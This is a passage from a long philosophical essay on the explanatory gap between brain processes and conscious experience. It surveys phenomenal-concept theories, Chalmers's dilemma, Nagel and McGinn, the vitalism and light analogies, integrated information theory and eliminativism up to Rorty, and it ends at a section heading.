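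Some fallacies remain tempting even after people recognise them. A gambler may know that coin tosses are independent and still feel, after five heads, that tails is due. But the gambler can also work out why heads and tails are equally likely on the next toss. Someone who has recognised the antipathetic fallacy knows only that one argument against pain being a brain process is bad, and still can't see how pain could be one.

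Robinson, a dualist, thinks the intuition does not depend on a fallacy. The brain states that go with seeing colours are very complex, involving the firing rates and timing of many neurons, but the difference between seeing red and seeing green seems simple. Dualists can explain this by saying that the experience and the brain state have different properties. Materialists might answer that a complex property can appear simple. Robinson replies that when something appears a certain way, it appears to have some property. A blue shirt in bad light may appear to be green, for example, and blue and green are two properties. Materialists who appeal to appearances therefore seem to need a second property as well.

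But people can fail to notice that something is complex without perceiving a further property of simplicity. A wood on a distant hill looks like a smooth green patch because nobody can make out the leaves, not because the wood has a second, leafless nature. Robinson admits that he cannot prove that materialists have no other explanation. He is right, though, that they need to explain why experiences have the particular character they do, and not just say that experiences and descriptions of the brain strike people differently.

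### Files that do not merge

Andrew Melnyk, an American materialist, suggested a cause that involves no bad reasoning. When people learn that Cicero is Tully, they combine what they knew about each, as if merging two files. Melnyk thought the brain might store concepts of experience in areas for sensation, and scientific concepts in areas for language. People who accepted that pain is a brain process would then be unable to merge the two files, which would leave them feeling that something was wrong.

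Papineau points out that our concepts of the redness of apples and the oiliness of rags are presumably just as closely tied to the senses. People should therefore find it just as hard to believe that redness is a way of reflecting light, and it is not obvious that they do. Melnyk replies that people do find it hard. In his view, they think of redness as whatever causes a certain impression in them, accept what physicists say about the apple's surface, and attribute any remaining puzzlement to the impression. Levine said much the same about heat and the feeling of warmth.

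The reply may be right about colour. But storing two concepts in different ways does not normally stop people from connecting them. A trained musician can look at a printed score and hear the tune in her head, although reading and hearing involve different parts of the brain. Melnyk would have to explain why no amount of training does the same for someone who studies pictures of neurons.

Shea offers a more practical explanation. People learn about things partly by keeping track of them. Someone who identifies a cat by its miaow can follow it around and discover that it purrs when stroked. Nobody can keep track of an experience of red like this, because it happens inside the head among many other processes. So the ways scientists identify the brain state never become connected to the way the person having the experience identifies it.

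He compares this with the history of genetics. In 1916 the British biologist William Bateson wrote that it was "inconceivable" that particles of chromatin, the material of chromosomes, could have the powers of genes. Bateson disliked microscopes and had no close colleague who was skilled with them, so he had little chance to connect his knowledge of chromosomes with his knowledge of heredity. Biologists have since learnt how DNA works, and the idea no longer seems strange. Shea thinks the obstacle to connecting experiences with brain states is also practical. If people could observe their own brain states as they had the experiences, they might begin to lose the intuition that the two are distinct.

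Bateson's mistake is a good reason not to trust claims about what is inconceivable. But biologists came to understand how chromosomes could carry heredity by finding out how DNA is copied and how cells use it, not just by tracking chromosomes. Someone who watched V4 light up on a screen whenever she saw red would have excellent evidence that the activity and the experience occur together, but a dualist would expect that too. Shea's proposal explains why people are slow to believe such identities. It is less clear that watching the screen would show her why the activity feels as it does.

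### A dilemma for materialists

Chalmers argues that no theory of phenomenal concepts can succeed, whatever special feature it proposes. He asks us to consider whether zombies would have concepts with this feature. He does not assume that zombies are possible, only that they are conceivable, which the materialists in question usually accept. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If we can conceive of physical duplicates of people whose concepts lack the feature, then the physical facts do not make it clear why people's concepts have it. There is a new explanatory gap, between the brain and phenomenal concepts.
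2. If we cannot conceive of this, then zombies as we conceive them have the feature too. But they do not know what people know about experience, so the feature does not explain people's knowledge.
3. So either nobody can explain the feature physically, or the feature does not explain what people know about their experiences.

To support the second step, he imagines a zombie Mary leaving her room. She becomes able to sort red things from green ones, and perhaps comes to know that she is in "this state" now. He thinks she learns nothing else, because she has no experience to learn about. He also imagines two zombies arguing. One insists that they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond how their brains function, and the other denies it. If two people had this argument, the materialists he is addressing would side with the first, but in the zombies' case the second seems right.

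The quotational theory illustrates the dilemma. Suppose an engineer builds a machine that can embed one of its internal states, N, in a representation of the form "that state: N". If the engineer replaces N with another state that does the same job, we have no reason to expect the machine to notice. It could know that it was in "that state", but not what the state was like in itself. Chalmers calls this a thin account, because we can explain it physically but it does not explain what Mary learns. On what he calls a thick account, the embedded state is a feeling. This may explain what Mary learns, but it takes consciousness for granted. He considers Papineau's theory thin and Loar's thick.

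Materialists have replied in four ways. Some accept a thick account and say that the link between the brain and phenomenal concepts is one more identity that nobody can derive. Chalmers considers this their most reasonable reply. But phenomenal concepts then give them no new reason to be materialists, so they need one from elsewhere. Papineau's main reason, that physical events have only physical causes, does not depend on any theory of concepts.

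Other materialists accept a thin account and try to explain only why people believe there is a gap and why they cannot reason from brains to feelings. Zombies would say and write everything that people do about the explanatory gap, so a physical account of zombies' concepts could explain all of those statements. Chalmers agrees that a thin account might do this much. He objects that these materialists also believe people really know something about their experiences that they could not infer from physics, and a thin account does not explain this knowledge.

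Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet reply that zombies would know as much as people do, but about different states. They use the word "schmenomenal" for the states a zombie calls conscious. When a zombie says "I am conscious", it means it has schmenomenal states, and it is right. Balog had defended a similar view and described imaginary yogis who can recognise their own brain states directly even when those states feel like nothing. Chalmers answers that a yogi in a new brain state would learn only that this sort of state is this sort of state, which is trivial. He adds that when people imagine zombies, they imagine beings whose inner life is much poorer than their own, rather than equally rich but different.

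The last reply is that an explanation need not rule out every conceivable alternative, a view Block and Stalnaker hold about water. Chalmers points out that if this view is correct, materialists can apply it directly to the original gap between the brain and pain, and do not need a theory of phenomenal concepts to explain that gap.

The dilemma shows that these theories cannot by themselves support materialism, but not that they are false. The second step relies on a judgement that zombies would know less than people do. Materialists can reply that their theory explains why people make this judgement even though it is mistaken. This reply will not persuade a dualist, because the materialist is assuming that a physical duplicate of a person would know the same things.

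The reply that accepts a thin account is probably the most useful one, even for dualists. If physical events have only physical causes, then something in the brain makes people say that there is an explanatory gap, and a physical account of how people think about experience has to explain why. That account would not help us understand how pain could be a brain process. An optician can explain why a colour-blind man confuses red with green without enabling him to tell them apart. Similarly, a theory of phenomenal concepts might explain why the identity seems brute without making it seem any less so.

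### Do people have such concepts?

In 2009 the philosophers Derek Ball and Michael Tye independently argued that phenomenal concepts, as these theories describe them, do not exist. Both rejected the assumption that Mary could not have the concept of seeing red until she had seen something red. Tye had earlier used such concepts to defend materialism.

Their argument builds on a 1979 example from Tyler Burge. A patient tells his doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so his belief is false, but it is still about arthritis. He has the concept, though he only partly understands it, because he shares the word with people who know more. Mary likewise shares the words "what it is like to see red" with people who have seen it. In her room she can wonder what it is like, and can believe correctly that it is more like seeing orange than like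 seeing green. When she comes out she can say "so this is what I was wondering about", which would make no sense if she had only just acquired the concept.

If Ball and Tye are right, Mary's discovery does not consist in gaining a new concept, and materialists need another answer to Jackson. Tye answers that she becomes acquainted with the experience. Someone can know many facts about Venice without knowing the city, and going there is a way to get to know it, not just to learn another fact.

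A defender of phenomenal concepts can agree that Mary shares the public concept of seeing red, but say that she gains a second concept when she leaves her room. Similarly, the desert walker may learn the botanist's name for the cactus and still have her own way of recognising it. Shea defines a phenomenal concept as one that a person acquires by having an experience and can then apply directly to herself when she has it again. Nothing Mary learnt in her room let her do that. A defender could also say that Mary had only a partial grasp of the concept and now has a full one. Explanations of the gap would then have to appeal to what a full grasp involves, but could otherwise stay much the same.

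Ball and Tye's argument therefore counts against a particular definition more than against the idea that people have a special way of thinking about their own experiences. The dilemma also applies to Tye's alternative. Chalmers gives direct acquaintance as an example of a thick account because it might well explain what Mary learns, but nobody would predict from a brain's structure that the brain could be acquainted with its own states in this way.

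## Matter is energy and life is chemistry

Theories of phenomenal concepts try to explain the gap through concepts people already have. But the gap may exist because people are missing something, such as a theory, a concept or a whole kind of fact. In that case, "pain is a brain process" could be intelligible and still look like a brute fact to everyone now alive.

### What the word "is" leaves out

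In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) thought that nobody could understand materialism yet, because nobody has any idea how it might be true, but he did not conclude that it is false. A materialist may reply that "mental events are physical events" is clear enough, since everyone knows what "are" means. Nagel answers that people who hear "X is Y" usually know roughly how both terms could refer to the same thing, and that they get this from background knowledge rather than from the word "is".

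Children learn that all matter is energy, and most of them grow up with no idea what makes this true. Physicists can explain it with Einstein's equation E = mc², which gives the energy of an object at rest as its mass times the square of the speed of light. A gram of anything therefore has about 90 trillion joules, and a sealed flask of water weighs very slightly more when it is hot. An early Greek philosopher who heard that matter is energy would have had no theory to explain it, and Nagel thinks people today are in the same position when they hear that pain is a brain process.

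The Greek was worse off in one way, because he had no concept of energy, while people today know what pain is and know a fair amount about brains. The modern child's situation is closer to ours, since the child knows the words "matter" and "energy" but can't see how matter could be energy. The child can learn some physics, but nobody has the theory that would connect pain with the brain.

Nagel also describes how people can have evidence for something they don't understand. Someone who knows nothing about insects locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. If he knows the safe stayed shut, he has good reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, but he has no idea in what sense. For all he knows, a tiny winged parasite ate the caterpillar and grew into the butterfly. Nagel thinks we may have this kind of evidence that sensations are physical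 processes.

Papineau and Hardcastle think nothing remains to ask once the evidence is in. The owner of the safe still has a question, though, and biologists can answer it. Inside the chrysalis, much of the caterpillar's body breaks down, and small clusters of cells that it already carried grow into wings and legs. But his question is about how one animal changed over several weeks. A pain and a brain process would have to be the same thing at the same moment, so no account of change could help explain how they are the same.

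### Why the theory is hard to find

Nagel assumes that there is something it is like to be a bat. But when he imagines hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in his mouth, he learns only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does. He concludes that facts about experience are tied to a particular point of view, and that only creatures similar enough to adopt it can fully grasp them.

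By contrast, a Martian scientist who could not see could still understand lightning as a physical event, but would never know how it looks to people. Scientists generally learn more about a thing by relying less on how it appears to human senses. If they did this with experience, they would leave out what they wanted to explain. Nagel therefore expects that the eventual theory will need basic terms that are neither clearly mental nor clearly physical.

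In a footnote, Nagel suggests why pain and the brain might seem separable even if a theory showed that they were not, an idea Hill later developed. People imagine a brain process by putting themselves in a state like seeing it, but they imagine a pain by putting themselves in a state like the pain itself. They can do either without the other, so they will always be able to imagine the pain without the process. If this is right, zombies might still seem possible after somebody had closed the explanatory gap.

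### A concept that people cannot form

Nagel left open the possibility that somebody would find the missing theory, but the British philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989) that nobody will. In Time magazine he compares people who try to understand how matter produces experience to "slugs trying to do Freudian psychoanalysis". He thinks that a natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains why it is conscious, but that human minds are "cognitively closed" to P, meaning they cannot form a concept of it. This does not make P any less real, just as electrons are real even though monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron.

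McGinn asks us to imagine minds that can form ideas only of things they have perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds work. Such creatures could see water freeze and wonder why, but they could never think of molecules. Freezing would always baffle them, even though it isn't miraculous. McGinn finds this comforting, since if he is right, consciousness seems miraculous only because of a limit on human thought.

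He calls centuries of failure suggestive but not conclusive, and rests his case instead on the claim that people could look for P in only two places. Introspection shows them their experiences but not how these depend on the brain. Observation of the brain shows them only things in space, such as cells and currents, whose behavior they can explain by referring to more things in space.

He also argues from the example of bats. A theory of how brains produce experiences would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences. Nobody could understand that explanation without a concept of those experiences, which people can't form. So it seems that people can't have the theory. But this argument rules out at most a theory that covers every creature. A theory of human pain would need only concepts that people already have, even if it did not apply to bats or to Levine's aliens.

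*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) separates two limits that McGinn treats as one. People may be unable to state a true theory, or they may state it but be unable to imagine how it could be true. Physicists, for example, use quantum mechanics with great success but cannot picture it. A team of scientists might similarly write down the correct theory of consciousness. This is a fair reason to doubt McGinn's pessimism about science, but it offers less hope of closing the explanatory gap. If people could state the theory and still not see how a brain process could hurt, the identity would remain brute for them.

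McGinn also has to show that P exists. He finds it implausible that the link between experiences and brain states is a brute fact, and he compares consciousness with life. He says we know that living things came from inorganic matter, so we expect an explanation of how this happened, whether or not anyone can find it. A dualist who believes in basic laws will not accept the comparison without an argument.

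### A kind of fact that people have missed

The Australian philosopher Daniel Stoljar made a more modest claim in his book *Ignorance and Imagination* (2006). He thinks we don't know about a kind of fact that helps to account for experience but is not itself about experience. He does not say what these facts are or that we could never know them.

Stoljar imagines slugs that live on a mosaic made of triangles and pieces shaped like pie slices. Some of the slices fit together into circles. The slugs can detect triangles and whole circles but not slices. A slug philosopher can easily imagine every triangle staying in place while all the circles disappear, and may conclude that circles are a basic feature of the mosaic, which is wrong because they are made of slices.

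People who imagine a zombie may be making the same mistake. They imagine a being that matches a person in every physical respect they know about, and they assume this covers everything except experience. If they do not know some of the relevant facts, they cannot tell what a perfect reasoner who knew those facts could rule out. Stoljar would therefore say that nobody knows enough to assert the first step of the zombie argument.

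In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad thought that no amount of knowledge about hydrogen and oxygen separately would give anyone reason to expect them to combine. He didn't know the relevant physics, which came two years later, when physicists used quantum mechanics to explain how two hydrogen atoms bond. Chemists have since explained water too. But Broad also said that an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability, who could work out the exact structure of ammonia, could not predict its smell, and quantum mechanics has not helped with that problem.

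Dualists say further discoveries in physics will not help either. Physicists describe how things are arranged and behave, so new physics would support only new conclusions about arrangement and behaviour. Stoljar can reply that the missing facts may be of some other kind, which would bring his view close to Russellian monism. His hypothesis weakens the zombie argument for dualism, but it cannot make any identity intelligible because it does not say what people would have to learn.

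### What vitalists believed

Life is the usual example of a mystery that science solved. Vitalists held that living things depend on something that ordinary physics and chemistry leave out. LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, quotes Searle, who says that people once could not see how matter could be alive, and that the puzzle gradually faded as they learned the biochemical mechanisms. Searle expects the same for consciousness. LaPorte examined what vitalists had claimed and found at least seven different theses called vitalism.

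In the early nineteenth century most scientists thought that only living tissue could make organic chemicals. In 1828 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, by heating ammonia with cyanate. The Swedish chemist Berzelius replied that urea could not be fully organic, and others worried that Wöhler had obtained his cyanate from an animal's horn. In 1845 Hermann Kolbe made acetic acid from purely inorganic materials. Vitalists then defended narrower claims. Louis Pasteur, for example, thought that fermentation required living organisms, but in 1897 Eduard Buchner fermented sugar using yeast juice that contained no living cells.

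Other vitalists believed in special forces. The French anatomist Xavier Bichat thought that organisms have their own forces, comparable to gravity. The German chemist Justus Liebig accepted that chemical forces carry out much of digestion but thought that a vital force had to regulate them. Neither man thought of these forces as spirits. Investigators who looked for them found only chemical processes.

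Hans Driesch did the most famous experiment in favour of vitalism in 1891. Wilhelm Roux had earlier killed one cell of a two-celled frog embryo, and the other had grown into half an embryo, so Roux inferred that each cell carries the machinery for only its own part of the body. Driesch separated the two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a whole animal. He concluded that something immaterial, which he called an entelechy, was guiding development. Biologists now know that both cells inherit a full set of genes and that cells in an embryo influence one another, so a cell on its own can develop differently from one with a neighbour.

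### The parallel with consciousness

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, imagines a vitalist who admits that biologists can explain reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, but calls these the easy problems and life itself the hard one. The vitalist says he can imagine something that does all these things and isn't alive. Dennett would tell him patiently that he can't. Dennett thinks Chalmers is in the same position when he says that explaining everything the brain does would leave experience unexplained. Hardcastle's imaginary sceptic about life makes a complaint similar to the vitalist's.

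In *The Hornswoggle Problem*, Patricia Churchland (1996) recalls that her high school biology teacher was a vitalist. The teacher could not imagine how living things could come from dead molecules, and concluded that biology and chemistry would never explain life. Churchland calls this an argument from ignorance. When scientists know little about a phenomenon, people's inability to imagine an explanation reflects their own limits rather than anything about the phenomenon.

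She adds that people are bad at judging which problems are hard. Nineteenth-century astronomers regarded a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit as a nuisance that more data would clear up, but explaining it took Einstein's theory of gravity. Finding out what stars are made of looked hopeless because nobody could fetch a sample. Then physicists discovered that each element gives off its own pattern of colours when heated, which let them identify the elements in a star from its light. Until 1953, many biologists expected to learn how proteins fold before they learnt how parents pass on their traits. The discovery of DNA's structure that year explained the basics of heredity, but biologists could not reliably predict the shapes of proteins until about 2020.

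Patricia Churchland also denies that scientists have solved the supposedly easy problems about the mind. People's signatures stay recognisable when they write with either hand, a foot or their mouth, and neuroscientists could not explain how the brain does this using such different muscles. She thinks it is too early to say that consciousness would still be a mystery after they had explained such abilities.

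Her examples are a good reason to distrust forecasts, including the forecast that neuroscience will close the gap. They have less force against Levine, who argues that an explanation of what a brain process does seems to be the wrong sort of thing to explain how pain feels. He does not base this claim on scientists' failure so far. He may be mistaken, but a list of surprising successes does not show where.

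### Were vitalists asking the same question?

Dennett imagines a vitalist who grants that a physical system performs the complex functions of living things, then asks why it should also be alive. Chalmers replies that real vitalists never asked this. They asked, "How could a mere physical system perform these complex functions?" In the case of consciousness, Chalmers is willing to grant that the brain does everything the behaviour requires, but he still wants to know why any of it comes with experience.

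LaPorte's history largely supports him. Wöhler, Pasteur and Driesch all asked whether ordinary chemistry could do a particular job. Each side knew what sort of experiment would count, even when they argued about the details. Dennett himself says that nobody would have taken vitalism seriously if vitalists had not had reproduction, metabolism and the like to explain. He replies that what puzzles people about consciousness is also what it does, such as moving them to tears or letting them fantasize. If he is right, there is nothing else to explain, but the history of biology does not show that he is right.

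Some vitalists did ask about experience. In 1939, the British author L. R. Wheeler used consciousness as one of his main arguments for vitalism. LaPorte points out that this question was the mind-body problem itself, which biochemists did not solve, rather than a parallel problem that they later solved. Other ideas once called vitalism are still respectable. The physiologist Claude Bernard called himself a "physical vitalist" because he thought that biology has its own problems and is not just applied chemistry, and many biologists today would agree.

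Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, sides with Dennett and thinks the analogy has merit. One point in its favour is that each time chemists explained something, vitalists retreated to something chemists had not explained. People have also retreated over the mind. Descartes thought that no machine could use language as people do. A sceptic may suspect that those who now accept that matter can perform all the mind's functions, and ask only about feeling, have made the last retreat available.

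This suspicion is reasonable, but the last step differs from the earlier ones. Pasteur moved from one function to another, and each time he could have been proved wrong. Someone who asks why a brain process hurts is no longer asking about a function, so no discovery about functions alone could refute them. Dennett takes this as a sign that the question is empty, while Levine thinks it is why the question is difficult. The comparison with life cannot show which of them is right, because hardly anyone asked for more once life's functions had been explained.

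In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Peter Godfrey-Smith hopes to explain living activity in terms of physical processes, thinking in terms of living activity, and experience in terms of thinking in a body with a metabolism. Explaining life would then be a step toward explaining experience and not just a precedent for it. The first two explanations concern what organisms do, so Levine's question would arise at the third.

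### A magnet in a dark room

Paul and Patricia Churchland prefer a comparison with light. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic who waves a bar magnet up and down in a dark room. Under Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, but the critic points out that the room stays pitch-black. The critic adds that luminance is the essential property of light, and that electricity and magnetism are forces, which could never constitute luminance by themselves.

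Churchland and Churchland invented this "luminous room" in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990) to reply to an argument by Searle about computers. Searle had described a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word, and concluded that following rules can never amount to understanding. The Churchlands think the luminous room argument and Searle's both assume what they are supposed to prove. Maxwell, they say, could have replied that the room really is full of light, but light too feeble for anyone to see. A hand moves a magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible light. If the hand moves back and forth once per second, each wave is about 300,000 kilometres long, and human eyes respond only to waves shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre.

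In 1996 Paul Churchland used the comparison to argue against the explanatory gap. He imagined a nineteenth-century philosopher who insists that physics leaves out luminance. This philosopher describes a blind woman who knows all of optics, and a universe physically like ours in which everything is dark. These arguments match the ones about Mary and zombies, and they are plainly wrong about light.

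Chalmers replies that the arguments about the blind woman and the dark universe sound plausible only because they appeal to the experience of seeing. The blind woman lacks that experience, and the dark universe makes sense only as one where the waves travel as usual but nobody sees anything. If luminance is separate from both the waves and the experience, there is no reason to believe in it. This reply seems right about the later version of the comparison. The original version is still instructive, because the critic in the dark room was wrongly certain that no motion of a magnet could be light.

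But Maxwell could explain the critic's mistake. The wave speed he derived from his equations matched the measured speed of light, and the same theory shows why a faster oscillation would be visible and a slower one would not. To use the comparison fully, a materialist would need to explain what change would turn an unfelt brain process into a felt one, and why.

### A theory that starts from experience

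Defenders of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, believe they have begun to develop such an account. In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) agree that an identity will always seem brute if scientists start from the brain and try to reach experience. They start from experience instead, which they say makes their own identity "not 'brute' but even 'intuitive'".

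They first look for features that every experience must have. Someone who tries to imagine an experience without unity, for instance, ends up imagining two unified experiences. They then turn each feature into a requirement on the causes and effects within a physical system. Unity becomes the requirement that the system affects itself as a whole, in a way that its separate parts would not. A system that meets all the requirements has a pattern of causes and effects that they call a Φ-structure (Φ is the Greek letter phi). The theory identifies how an experience feels with the shape of this pattern, and the amount of experience with a number, Φ.

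Nagel had suggested something similar at the end of his paper. He called for an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences in terms understandable to creatures who could not have them. He expected it to work best for the structure of perception, and he thought it would leave something out.

The theory does best with the experience of space. A blank wall seems to consist of regions that contain smaller regions and overlap with others, and the theory's defenders look for the same relations among causes and effects in the brain. If they find these relations, a person could see some likeness between the experience and the brain, which is more than a correlation. They cannot make this comparison for red, because nobody can find parts in the experience of red by introspection. Hendren and colleagues suppose each colour corresponds to a structure called a kernel, but they admit this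 is "just a placeholder for now".

They propose using people's judgements of how similar colours are, which researchers have collected for 93 colours. If the theory is correct, the kernels worked out from the relevant brain cells should be related in the same way, with the kernel for red closer to the one for orange than to the one for blue. This risks circularity, because they also suggest using the judgements to pick out which part of a kernel matters. A fair test would use judgements that were not used to make that choice. Tastes would be a good case, since it isn't obvious whether most people find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white.

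Passing this test would be a considerable achievement, and it would explain why red looks more like orange than like blue, but not why red looks like anything at all. The method also has a logical gap, because even if every experience has to be unified, it does not follow that every system unified in the right way has an experience. The theory's defenders conjecture that the right kind of unity is enough for experience, but a zombie is supposed to have that unity and still lack experience.

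Full success would resemble Chalmers and Jackson's derivation of water from physics. A researcher given an unlabelled Φ-structure would have to work out that it was a pain and not an itch or a patch of red, and see why any system with that structure must feel it. Predicting the experience correctly would be strong evidence for the identity even if the researcher had only learnt which shapes go with which reports, but the identity would be intelligible only if the researcher could derive the experience from the structure itself.

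## Demons, caloric and discarded words

Integrated information theorists keep the idea of experience and look for something physical that experience could be. But some old words refer to nothing. Scientists found that lightning is an electric discharge, but there are no demons, so nobody who has learnt about viruses asks how a virus could be a demon. In the 1960s some philosophers suggested that sensations might turn out to be like demons. If they were right, nobody would have to understand how a brain process could be a sensation, because there would be no such identity.

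### Why nobody asks about caloric

When physicists worked out what heat is, they kept the word "heat" and dropped the word "caloric". In the late eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier and many other chemists thought that heat was an invisible, weightless fluid called caloric, whose particles repel one another but cling to ordinary matter. In their theory, a hot poker cools in a bucket of water because caloric spreads from the iron into the water. Metal expands when heated because the extra caloric pushes the metal's particles apart. Melting ice takes in caloric without getting warmer because the caloric combines with the ice to make water.

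Caloric theorists also made successful predictions. Newton's calculated speed of sound was well below the measured one. Pierre-Simon Laplace thought that when a sound wave squeezes the air, it forces out hidden caloric, which briefly warms the air. When he allowed for this warming, the calculated speed came close to the measured one.

Supporters of the caloric theory thought that heat was a fluid that could not be created or destroyed. In 1798 Count Rumford, who supervised the boring of cannon in Munich, reported that grinding a blunt borer against a brass cannon had boiled the surrounding water in two and a half hours. The friction seemed able to produce heat for as long as the horses kept working, although a fixed stock of fluid should have run out. In the 1840s James Joule stirred water with paddles and found that a given amount of work always produces the same amount of heat. Physicists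 came to see heat as a form of energy rather than a substance.

Nobody now asks how moving molecules could produce caloric, because the molecules explain the poker, the expanding metal and the cannon without it. Physicists concluded that caloric did not exist, rather than that it was molecular motion, because the two were too different. Caloric was supposed to be a fluid that friction could not create, whereas friction does create molecular motion. Physicists kept the word "heat" because people could call a poker hot without assuming that heat was a fluid.

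The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* draws the same contrast between light and demons. Physicists greatly changed their ideas about light when they identified it with electromagnetic waves, but they never said that light didn't exist. Doctors who study strange behaviour have found nothing similar enough to an evil spirit to count as a demon. Philosophers usually call the kind of change that happened with light reduction, and the kind that happened with demons elimination.

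### Feyerabend and Quine

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued in 1963 that materialists concede too much when they say that sensations are brain processes. He thought we ordinarily conceive of sensations as non-physical, so identifying them with brain processes would give those processes the non-physical features that materialists hoped to get rid of. In the same way, a doctor who said that demonic possession is epilepsy might have to explain how epilepsy could hate God.

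Feyerabend advised developing a purely physical account of people and letting it replace the old vocabulary. Critics said that nobody could state such a view without contradicting what words like "pain" mean. According to *Method Before Ontology* (Tümkaya, 2026), Feyerabend answered that everyday talk about the mind is itself a theory, and that people who deny this are protecting it from the evidence.

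The word "pain" probably doesn't imply anything non-physical. Most people in Díaz's first surveys accepted that pain is just brain activity, and few of them can have thought they were contradicting themselves. Feyerabend's proposal may also leave the explanatory gap open. Closer To Truth's *Feyerabend's Revisable, Disposable Mind* presents him as allowing that experience may be real even if concepts such as pain and sensation are obsolete. If so, people with better concepts could still ask how the brain accounts for the experience.

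The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that there was much difference between identifying pains with bodily states and denying that pains exist. In *Word and Object* (1960) he remarked that the bodily states "exist anyway; why add the others?" He then asked whether a materialist who says this is rejecting pain or explaining what it is, and concluded that the distinction is "unreal".

Quine's model was mathematics. Mathematicians often need ordered pairs, in which (3, 5) differs from (5, 3). A set has no order, so {3, 5} and {5, 3} are the same set. But mathematicians can use the set {{3}, {3, 5}} for (3, 5) and {{5}, {3, 5}} for (5, 3), and everything they want to say about ordered pairs is true of these sets. Quine thought it made no difference whether we say that they have discovered what ordered pairs are or that they have shown how to do without them.

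This seems right about ordered pairs, because mathematicians only need a pair to preserve the order of its members. But people who feel the explanatory gap want the concept of pain to do more than explain why someone asks for an aspirin, so they will not agree that the concept of a brain state can fully replace it.

### A tribe that sees demons

The American philosopher Richard Rorty made the most detailed proposal in *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories* (1965). He was answering critics who said that sensations and brain processes cannot be identical because they have different properties. An after-image can be dim or fading, for instance, but it seems to make no sense to say this of a brain process. Smart had tried to avoid this problem by rephrasing reports of sensations, but Rorty thought this was unnecessary. When people say that demonic possession is a form of psychosis, they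 mean that what people used to call "demonic possession" is a form of psychosis, and they do not have to find a demon's properties in the patient. Rorty suggested that what people now call "sensations" might be brain processes in the same sense.

Rorty imagines a tribe that thinks a different demon causes each illness. After eating sacred mushrooms, its witch-doctors see these demons near their patients. A blue demon with a long nose appears near epileptics, and a fat red one near people with pneumonia. The red demon dislikes a certain mould, so the witch-doctors give it to those patients.

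Visitors who know about germs will tell the tribe that there are no demons. But a clever witch-doctor can reply that the visitors have shown only that demons and germs always occur together, and that mushrooms sometimes make people hallucinate. Perhaps an illness requires both a germ and a demon. The tribe's predictions may all have been correct. Rorty thinks the visitors can answer only that medicine is simpler without demons. If the visitors accepted demons, they would have to explain why only witch-doctors can see them and why germs cannot cause illness on their own.

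The tribe uses the word "demon" both to explain illnesses and to report what the witch-doctors see. The visitors explain the illnesses by germs and say that the witch-doctors were reporting hallucinations. People likewise use "pain" both to explain someone's limp and to report what is happening to themselves. Rorty thinks that people could one day use talk of brain processes for both purposes. Scientists would tell people who said they were in pain that they had been reporting a brain process, and that saying "My C-fibres are firing" would be simpler.

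Discarding talk of pain would remove the explanatory gap by removing one side of the identity. To ask how C-fibre firing could be pain, a person needs the word "pain" or an equivalent. People without one could still say that a hot stove made their C-fibres fire and that the firing made them pull away. But they would have no second thing to connect with the firing, just as physicists have no caloric to connect with the motion of molecules. Papineau keeps both terms and denies that the identity needs explaining, whereas Rorty thinks people could do without one of them.

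Rorty did not expect people to stop talking about sensations, and he admitted that only a fanatical materialist would bother. He claimed only that people could stop and still describe and predict everything they can now. He thought they could in principle even drop the word "table" and talk about clouds of molecules, but it would be so inconvenient that nobody suggests it. He thought this inconvenience was the only reason people say that tables exist and demons do not. In his view, if most people had always seen pink rats that nobody could touch or catch, they would probably say that the rats are "nothing but" hallucinations, and only gradually come to say that there are none.

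### What people were reporting

Rorty saw that sensations are harder to discard than demons. When people stop believing in something they thought they saw, they usually say it was only in the mind, which he calls "that great dumping-ground of out-dated entities". This does not work for sensations, because they are already in the mind. Rorty therefore has to say that people who report pains have been reporting brain processes all along.

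This sounds odd, because people learn about brain processes from instruments but seem to know about their pains directly. Rorty replies that people can report something without knowing what it is. If parents teach a child to say "it hurts" when the child's C-fibres are firing, the child learns to report that the fibres are firing, even if nobody in the family has heard of C-fibres.

But most people would say that the child first felt the pain and then learnt a word for it. Rorty rejects this because he thinks there is no awareness before language. He does not argue for this claim, because he thinks Ludwig Wittgenstein and his followers have already established it. The claim is hard to believe, because when a nurse pricks a newborn baby's heel for a blood test, the baby screams, and nearly everyone thinks that it hurts. If they are right, neither pain nor the gap depends on having a word for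 pain.

The philosopher Kurt Baier raised another difficulty. People can be wrong about what their brains are doing, but Baier thought that nobody could be wrong about being in pain. Rorty imagines that scientists have found the same brain process in everyone who reports pain. Jones burns himself and winces, and a machine detects the process, but Jones sincerely says that he feels no pain. He may have an unusual sensation, or he may not understand the word "pain". Rorty argues that nobody could tell which, so it means little to say that Jones cannot be mistaken. He adds that if children learnt the word from a portable machine that murmured "pain" whenever the process occurred, people might come to trust the machine over the speaker.

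Other people might well stop trusting Jones's reports, but that would not settle what Jones feels. Smart, though a materialist, said that while he felt a pain, no machine could make him take back the statement that he was in pain.

### The Antipodeans

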